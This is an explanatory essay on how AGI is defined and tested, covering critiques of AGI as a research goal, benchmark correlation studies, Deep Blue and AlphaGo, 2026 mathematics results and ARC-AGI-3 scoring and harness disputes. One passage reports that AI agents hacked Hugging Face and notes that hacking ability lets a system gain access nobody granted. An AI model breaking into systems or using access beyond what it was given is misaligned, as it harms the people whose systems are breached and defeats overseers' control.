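- The illusion of consensus occurs when people use the same word for different goals. Chollet's fast learner and OpenAI's autonomous worker are both called AGI, so two teams can think they agree while trying to build different machines.
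- "Supercharging bad science" means making claims too vague to refute. For example, some researchers took a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word with no agreed test.
- Presuming value-neutrality is presenting a choice about values as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence here. Its formula looks objective, but it takes no account of which abilities people want machines to have.
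- The goal lottery occurs when incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a poorly justified goal. Top benchmark scores bring money and prestige even if they say little about real use. For this reason, the paper is sceptical that Chollet's ARC puzzles do more good than harm.
- Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off difficult decisions. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but an algorithm meant for "any environment" has no such conditions.
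- Normalised exclusion means leaving affected people and relevant experts out of decisions. Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after its discovery.

The paper gives better evidence that these problems exist than that the pursuit of AGI makes them worse. Researchers would probably try to maximize their scores even if every benchmark tested a specific product, and the image-recognition failure happened in a narrow application. The argument about generality debt is more convincing because that problem follows directly from the aim of building a system for every purpose.

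Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals much more specifically. They also recommend that researchers pursue many goals by many methods, for instance by spreading computing resources more evenly, and give more people a say in the goals, including users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

They also consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough. They accept that some proposals avoid some of the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with setting out the disagreements openly. But they think AGI appeals mainly because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They expect the word to encourage hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field still wants one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human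 beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so researchers would still have to turn it into specific goals.

### The case for putting adoption first

If the benefits of AI depend on how people use it, governments can do more by helping them use it well than by racing to build AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this policy. They oppose a "Manhattan Project for AGI" because nobody could tell when it had succeeded or how much more money it needed.

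They apply the same reasoning to competition between the United States and China. In 2025 they judged that Chinese companies were at most six to 12 months behind in AI models, but China was well behind in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training. They argue that if AI takes decades to change an economy, a lead of a few months in models matters little compared with the ability to use them. They draw on work by Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain more from using general-purpose technologies effectively than from inventing them.

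The advice for businesses is to run careful experiments before automating an important process. These experiments need to measure more than average accuracy. Narayanan gives the example of an AI agent that is right 70% of the time. It might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it almost useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished the two cases.

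The team therefore measured consistency and three other aspects of reliability: whether an agent still worked after small changes in its surroundings, whether it could tell if it had succeeded, and whether its mistakes were recoverable. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This supports testing AI for particular uses, because a hospital may need much higher reliability than someone looking for short story ideas.

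*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI could spread gradually at first and still be unlike any earlier technology. It accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while their adversaries improve their weapons. On this view the speed of invention matters again, because a lead of a few months could make a large difference in a conflict.

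### What application tests can miss

One reason to keep generality as a research goal is that general systems have overtaken many specialised ones. GPT-6 Astra overtook them at handling objects with robots, as commercial language models did on the ARC puzzles. Even where a specialised program is still better, a general system may be able to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine a future model that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program.

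Anyone who would fund only specific applications might have missed the advances that improved many applications at once. Application tests are still needed, though. A general model that writes excellent contracts may write unsafe prescriptions, so a hospital has to check the prescriptions.

Application tests, such as those of customer service or legal drafting, can also miss dangers that arise before there is a product to test. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic warns that an AI system may soon be smart enough to develop its own successor, which could start a cycle of self-improvement and transform the economy. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. This research could happen inside a company while its public products stayed the same. Altman also gives the example of a model that makes it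 easier to create a new pathogen.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They want early warnings of self-improvement, but they point out that either AGI or self-improvement could arrive without the other. Testers can therefore measure the dangerous abilities directly without deciding whether a system is an AGI.

Their separation of capability from power is harder to defend, because some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that can break into computers, for example, may gain access that nobody chose to give it. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's AI agents have already hacked the AI company Hugging Face. People still decide how securely to confine a system, but to decide that, they need to know what it can do.

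Work-based tests also go out of date as work changes. Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, observes that people whose tasks AI takes over often move to new tasks, such as setting goals for AI systems and monitoring them. A test built from last year's tasks would miss the new ones. Testers can update the test, but then results from different years are hard to compare.

The charter definition has a version of this problem too, because automating a task lowers its price and therefore its share of economically valuable work. Suppose AI outperforms people at tasks worth $60 out of every $100 in an economy. If competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90% and nothing else changes, they are worth $6 out of $46, or 13%. The AI is as capable as before, but it no longer outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Testers could avoid this by fixing the list of tasks and their prices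 in advance, but the list would stop matching the economy as it changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same process to argue against sudden mass unemployment. They write that humans are "a moving target" because people will shift to tasks that AI has not yet automated. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that this argument holds only while such tasks exist. If AI can eventually do everything better than people can, they will have no tasks left to move to. theahura also suggests that developers could get there by paying people to record themselves doing a task and adding the recordings to the next round of training.

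But recordings of old tasks do not necessarily prepare a machine for new ones. If people can learn a new job in a week and a machine needs thousands of recordings, people will keep some advantage whenever work changes, which they would lose if the machine learned as quickly as they do. So Chollet's question about how efficiently a machine learns matters even to someone who cares only about jobs.

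### The critics after the advances of 2026

Some critics reject the whole idea of AGI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s and call its continuing influence a scandal. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that terms such as "superintelligence" distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect public concern. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label as well.

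Criticism of the language is compatible with almost any level of AI ability, so the year's advances do not refute it. Advances can more easily refute claims about what the systems can do. In 2025, Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. By the end of 2026, models that began as word predictors were controlling robots and proving theorems, so predicting words turned out to be much less narrow than that description suggested.

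In his July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan shifted his emphasis and agreed with one version of the claim that AGI is "already here". He said existing models already have the potential to transform the economy, and that people will remove the obstacles over a couple of decades even if the models never improve. But he still denied that anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

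He proposed four separate milestones instead of one: AI that improves itself, AI that resembles human thought, AI that transforms the economy and AI that far exceeds people. He thinks none of them guarantees any other. A self-improving system might become much faster without becoming more creative, and even a superintelligent one would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human invention, with possible exceptions in narrow areas such as certain mathematical problems. But the theorems that AI systems proved later that year make mathematics look like a large exception.

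In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (October 2026) describe AGI as the completion of a project to automate all human labour, and propose more research into AI that works with people. They want systems to reveal their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that users can intervene. To explain why, they imagine coding agents that produce finished programs but no readable code. Engineers could use these programs but could hardly correct or build on them. A test of finished work alone would give such an agent the same score as one that wrote readable code.

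In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation to study the obstacles between AI's abilities and its effects on society. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. One of their main projects is to measure progress towards self-improving AI. Most tests of this use tasks with easily checked answers, so their project gives AI agents long, open-ended research problems. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

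## Do superhuman results on narrow tasks show general ability?

Programs have beaten the best humans at chess, Go and many other single tasks, and people have often taken these wins as signs of general intelligence. The standard objection has two premises:

1. Some tasks have a solution that is useless for anything else.
2. A system that relies on such a solution can beat everyone at the task and still be unable to do any other.

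A superhuman score therefore does not show generality by itself. It could for a task that has no narrow solution, but such tasks are hard to identify, and experts wrongly thought for decades that chess was one.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no chess-only program would ever beat everyone (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). He thought that such a strong player would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. According to the Computer History Museum, the founders of AI saw logic as the basis of intelligence and chess as a model problem. Two of them, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, believed that the methods behind a good chess program would solve all the other problems of AI.

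IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching quickly. A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each and so on, then uses a formula to rate the resulting positions. With 38 choices at every turn, looking six turns ahead produces about 3 billion positions. Programs save time by dropping a move as soon as they find a strong reply to it. If this cuts the choices to six per turn, only about 47,000 positions remain. Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from 20 years earlier, but on much faster hardware. Its designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference describe a system of 30 linked computers, each with 16 special chess chips, that examined an average of 200 million positions a second.

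Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, Davis, a computer scientist, pointed out that it could not answer questions beginners learn to answer in their first lessons, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Deep Blue's makers did not call it intelligent either, and said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would run out and the machine would stay where it was.

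Even so, some scientists hailed the win as a landmark on the way to human-level AI, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. The AI pioneer John McCarthy was less impressed. In a 1997 review, available on the SWI-Prolog website, he noted that a Russian mathematician had called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning a simple subject that could lead to general discoveries. McCarthy thought chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing and ended up mainly with "very fast fruit flies".

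Go was too complex for programs that relied on this kind of search. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to recognise promising moves from human games and from playing against itself. This method was more general than Deep Blue's, because the program learned its strategy instead of getting it from engineers. But the finished program could only play Go. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and trained a separate network for each. Its results were good evidence that the method was general, but each network could play only the game it was trained on.

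### When the inference is sound

A success is evidence of generality if general systems are much more likely to succeed than narrow ones. Suppose a tester thinks a system has a 10% chance of being general, and that general systems pass a test 90% of the time. If narrow systems built for the test pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the tester's estimate only to 11%. If narrow systems pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 67%. Hofstadter had in effect assumed that narrow programs had almost no chance of beating everyone at chess.

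A system that succeeds at many very different tasks without modification is less likely to rely on narrow solutions, since it would need a separate one for each task. The system must be unmodified because a company could sell a chess program and a translator under the same name. Even so, a fixed set of tasks doesn't rule out narrow solutions. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that scoring well on any such set is itself one specific task. Developers can build a system for that task, as they once did for chess.

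Developers have much less chance to build task-specific solutions into a system if they do not know the tasks in advance. Chollet notes that human intelligence tests likewise assume that nobody has practised the tasks. Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, had years to prepare for chess, a game whose rules never changed.

When scores on different tasks rise together, success on one task helps predict success on others. Researchers have measured this relationship across hundreds of models.

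### The general factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests in areas such as mathematics, reading, law and health.

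Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor, a statistical summary of what the tests have in common, accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, found that a general factor accounted for 75%.

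A model's score on one of these benchmarks is therefore a good guide to its scores on the others. But the tests were all in text and none measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence". Part of the difference from people may also come from test length, because models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes their scores less noisy. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

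A strong general factor appears whenever some models do consistently better than others across the tests, even if all of them do badly, so it does not show that the models are good at anything. The 591 models averaged only 18% on one set of school arithmetic problems.

Nor does the factor prove that each model has a single general ability. It follows mathematically from the correlations. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the weighted total that best captures the differences between models accounts for this share of the variation:

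(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.71, a general factor accounts for 77% of the variance in their scores. Calculating that share doesn't explain why the scores are correlated. *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh* (2008), part of a dispute about human intelligence, criticizes psychologists on this ground for treating a general factor as confirmation of their theory.

Suppose several companies sell programs with separate modules for arithmetic, history and translation, and richer companies make better versions of all three. Scores in the three subjects will be strongly correlated across programs, even though no program has an ability that serves more than one subject. Real models also differ in their resources. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training.

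Another possible explanation is that newer models are better at everything. Krakauer (2026) checked this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* with 19 models and five benchmarks. The main component accounted for 90% of the variation in the original scores and 77% after removing the trend over time. Release dates therefore explain some of the pattern but not most of it. The rest could come from size, shared training data or a general ability.

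Krakauer also found signs that the pattern was weakening. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. He interprets this as growing specialisation. The later group had only four models, though, and some benchmarks were nearly saturated. When every model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are small, so correlations can fall even if the relationship between abilities hasn't changed.

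Experiments on individual models would be more informative. Researchers could train a model on one skill and check whether unrelated skills improve, or disable part of it and record which skills fail together.

### The claim that AGI arrived with language models

Some researchers think language models were general from the start. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argues that models such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, do many kinds of task, work in dozens of languages and, in principle, handle any kind of sensory data. They could also learn a new task from a description or a few examples, which Deep Blue could not, and the paper treats this ability as especially important. For instance, a user could ask for "equiantonyms", a made-up term for opposites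 with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take".

They compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On this view, later models improve on AGI, much as later computers improved on ENIAC.

Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it could go on to master everything else. Predicting the next word of a text is a narrow task, but doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Musser points out that people's other abilities don't depend on language in this way, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in the models. Correlations between benchmark scores cannot show whether he is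 right, because his claim is about how each model works internally.

*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus and Davis, 2023) gives three main replies to the claim that AGI has arrived. First, the models of the time were not competent at many tasks that people can do in words. They could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up. Second, wide usefulness is not the same as general intelligence. Graphics chips designed for video games turned out to be good for training AI, but nobody calls them AGI. Third, researchers in robotics and planning mostly used other methods, which would have been strange if language models could do everything.

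The last reply looks weak now, because GPT-6 Astra had beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects by September 2026. The comparison with graphics chips is also weak, because a chip needs a new program for each use, while a language model may need only a new request. The first reply is much better, because a system that can be asked for anything may still be unable to do it, just as a fluent speaker can understand a description of heart surgery but be very bad at performing it. Whether AGI had arrived by 2023 therefore depends on how well the definition requires a system to perform, as well as how general it must be.

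*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a new version of the argument with better evidence about competence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and the next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two levels, and argued that requiring the third would be unfair because people count as generally intelligent without it.

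Philosophers Daniel Story and Tim Maudlin responded in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Story objected that Chen and colleagues base their definition on the tasks humans can do but dismiss a requirement for physical abilities as human-centred bias. Maudlin argued that good answers cannot define intelligence, because a large enough table could store an answer to every question without being intelligent. He thinks it is reasonable to consider how a system produces its answers as well as how good they are.

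Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*. He argues that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this is enough to explain their behaviour without attributing intelligence to them. But explaining how a system works does not show that it lacks intelligence. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain produces thought.

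### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Later in 2026, AI systems solved famous problems in several areas of mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October, an internal Claude model helped refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly computers can solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that the model found the core algorithm with no human input.

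The widest trial also came in October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Few mathematicians could make progress on that share of open problems in so many areas.

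The solvers were general models, not provers built for one problem, so these results are much better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's win. Nobody knew the answers, so the developers could not have programmed them in. This also answers the suggestion that the models might work like Maudlin's table, which somebody would have had to fill in. The models could still have borrowed ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up his approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. If he is right, the model deserves less credit for the idea, but the proof is still correct.

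The results are clearer evidence of broad ability within mathematics than of ability beyond it. Computers can check many proofs automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of marked attempts, and thousands of agents can discard their mistakes. Most work cannot be checked this way. When AI agents tackled open-ended research questions in the same year, expert reviewers rejected their papers. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores cannot show that a system meets every requirement for general intelligence, because the benchmarks do not test every requirement. A large collection of proofs does not test every requirement either.

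Successes by different models also don't show that any one system has general ability. The October manuscripts came from an unreleased system, while GPT-6 Astra handled objects with robots and did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Testers would have to give the same model all three kinds of task to show that one system can do them all.

Still, the proofs weaken one common objection. In September, Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A month later, this was much harder to say of the best models in mathematics. Some of the year's results may even reach the third level described by Chen and colleagues.

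### Do critics move the goalposts?

Chess was a popular test of machine intelligence until soon after Deep Blue won. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes how people generally raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The author's friend suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Hofstadter has similarly charged that people dismiss a skill as mechanical once machines have it. Yet he also dismissed Deep Blue, and Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think* quotes him asking "so what?" because Deep Blue's play revealed nothing about how people play.

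Sceptics also accuse their opponents of moving the goalposts. Marcus and Davis called the 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig "an epic act of goal-post shifting" because it lowered the standard for AGI. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) made the same criticism of the essay. The dispute also has commercial consequences. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft updated in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and the panel's decision affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

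Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two different changes. One is raising the bar, which means demanding a higher level of the same ability. Critics do this if they first require the reasoning of a typical adult and later require that of a Nobel laureate. Scientific American's list of newer demands includes writing prizewinning fiction and making a fortune on the stock market, which almost no human could do. These may be sensible tests of superintelligence, but they are too hard for a definition based on ordinary people.

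Critics can also discover that a test was a poor proxy, meaning that a system can pass it without having the ability it was supposed to reveal. After Deep Blue won at chess, critics pointed out that its search was useless for other tasks and that it could not answer a beginner's questions about the game. None of them demanded better chess. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) describes people rushing to say after the match that the machine was not intelligent. Davis had made the same criticism before Deep Blue won, so it was not just a reaction to the result, as the haste might suggest.

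The Turing test is a similar case. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. But older chatbots had already fooled some judges by abruptly changing the subject, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn against mistaking fluent language for intelligence. The test is a poor proxy for general intelligence, but it can still measure something worthwhile, and GPT-4.5's result shows that the model could imitate people in conversation very well.

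Rejecting a test after a system passes it is reasonable if there is evidence of how the system passed and of a related task it fails. Without such evidence, calling the test a "poor proxy" can become an excuse that keeps any opinion about AI from being proved wrong. To avoid this, people who doubt that the proofs of 2026 show general ability could name tasks now that they expect the same models to fail, such as research problems with no automatic check, and people who think the models are general could name tasks they expect them to pass. Both sides would then have to accept the results.

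## Does passing a test of learning show general intelligence? The ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, measures how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar games. Before the release, its designers predicted that AI systems would need many more moves than people, even in games the systems finished. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

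ARC Prize views AGI as the ability to learn any task a person can, and it built ARC-AGI-3 to measure the remaining gap between people and machines. GPT-6 Astra nearly closed that gap in September, but ARC Prize did not call the model an AGI.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. AI models are told only that they are playing a game, that they should try to win and how to send their moves.

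*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called ls20, in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol. The player has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. A new player has to discover all of this by trying things.

The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities that the games target. The first is exploration, since the player gets information only by acting. The second is modelling, which means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. The third is goal-setting, or working out what to aim for, and the fourth is planning and carrying out a route to the goal. The older ARC puzzles mainly tested modelling, because the solver got all the evidence at once and was told what to produce.

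The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check this, they compared the programs that solve the games. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if two games each had a 400-line solution, a single 400-line program that solved both would suggest that they shared most of their rules.

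Like the older puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, so they use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers had a program play at random for a million steps, and it was not supposed to be able to beat any level after the first.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and 55 are fully private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data but accepts that some may leak. It reserves the fully private games for a competition. The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones, so scores on different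 sets are hard to compare.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level that an AI system completes, the formula is:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among the first-time players who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, the AI that took 20 actions would score 50%. According to the launch paper, official tests stop a model once it has used five times the baseline, so in practice the model that needed 100 actions would score zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for any length of time between them.

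Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, and add up to 15. An AI that finishes only the first four levels can earn at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The total score is the average over all the games.

A player who beats the baseline earns a small bonus, but the launch paper is inconsistent about its size. The paper's formula caps the ratio of actions at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 132%, while its text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation also gives 115%.

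The difference between a maximum of 115% per level and one of 132% can change a game's score. Suppose an AI uses half the baseline number of actions on the first four levels of a five-level game, then takes 50 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 40. It earns 64% for that level. Its score for the game is 98% with the lower maximum and 100% with the higher one, because the larger bonuses on the first four levels make up for the weak last level.

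Until 14 April 2026, the cap was 100% and the baseline was the second-best human player (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky player or weak level had affected scores too much, and reports that the two changes together had an effect of about half a percentage point. Bonuses can now make up for a weak level, so the article's interpretation of a 100% score as matching the median person on every level is slightly too strong. In the five-level example, an AI with full bonuses on the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last one and still score 100% for the game.

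### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows some of the main results. The March scores are from the launch paper, those for Astra's September runs are from ARC Prize's report on the model, and the rest are from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official minimal set-up |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
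| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. The results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter run, so some later scores probably come from that kind of harness too.

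The early failures came from misunderstanding the games as well as from slow play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that scored under 1% in spring 2026. The models often found out what a key did without working out why it mattered. They also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, took ls20 for Breakout. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that the model still beat it in 37 actions. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

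By September, Astra was writing notes on the rules, positions and planned moves in a shorthand it had invented. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced.

Models with similar scores on the older puzzles can also score very differently on the games. On ARC-AGI-2, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, but on ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Different harnesses might explain part of this gap, but it still suggests that a model's ability to work out a rule from complete evidence poorly predicts how well it can gather the evidence itself.

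### The dispute over harnesses

At launch, ARC Prize refused to use special harnesses for official scores. It gave every model the same short instructions and no tools, and put results from other set-ups on a separate community leaderboard. It reasoned that developers could build human knowledge of the games into a harness, and the score would then measure the developers' intelligence instead of the model's.

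Good evidence supported this worry. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on other games. In one variant of the game tr87, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In the game bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) raises a different objection, that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still read its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

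OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

Other researchers improved the same model's results even further by letting it write code. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program against every past move, uses it to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. Rodionov (2026) tested a similar approach in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*.

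| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's agent that checks its program against past moves | about 99% |

The model was evidently much better at learning the games than its official score suggested. But the higher scores are weak evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar games. The public games came out before GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training data may have included them. Rodionov warns that the results show only that the agent has saturated the public set. The human players also had no way to write and run code.

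The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because OpenAI's score comes from the public games and the Opus score from the semi-private ones. The article also reports a more useful distinction from Chollet, who would bar harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allow general settings that are available to every customer. He accepted that companies might then compete under different conditions, as long as testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

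ARC Prize adopted this approach in September and now reports both kinds of result. It no longer tests every model in the same way, as it did at launch, but it keeps the more important rule against tailor-made help. In its launch paper, it had predicted that companies would build the most general ideas from harnesses into their own systems. ARC Prize has promised to label each harness clearly under the new policy, but its results page still shows one unlabeled score for each model.

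### What Astra's two scores measure

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses and at several reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons privately before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
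| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The standard harness keeps only the notes that Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning and summarises long histories. A person tested under the standard conditions would forget every thought after each move and have to rely on a notebook.

Reasoning effort affects scores greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so the small differences in the adapter column could be due to chance. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to put its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

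The standard score shows how well Astra learns when it has to record everything important in notes, and it allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. The adapter score is better for comparing Astra's learning with people's, because it shows how well Astra learns when it can remember its own thinking. This is closer to the conditions for the human players, who had no notebook but could use their memory. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under the standard conditions too.

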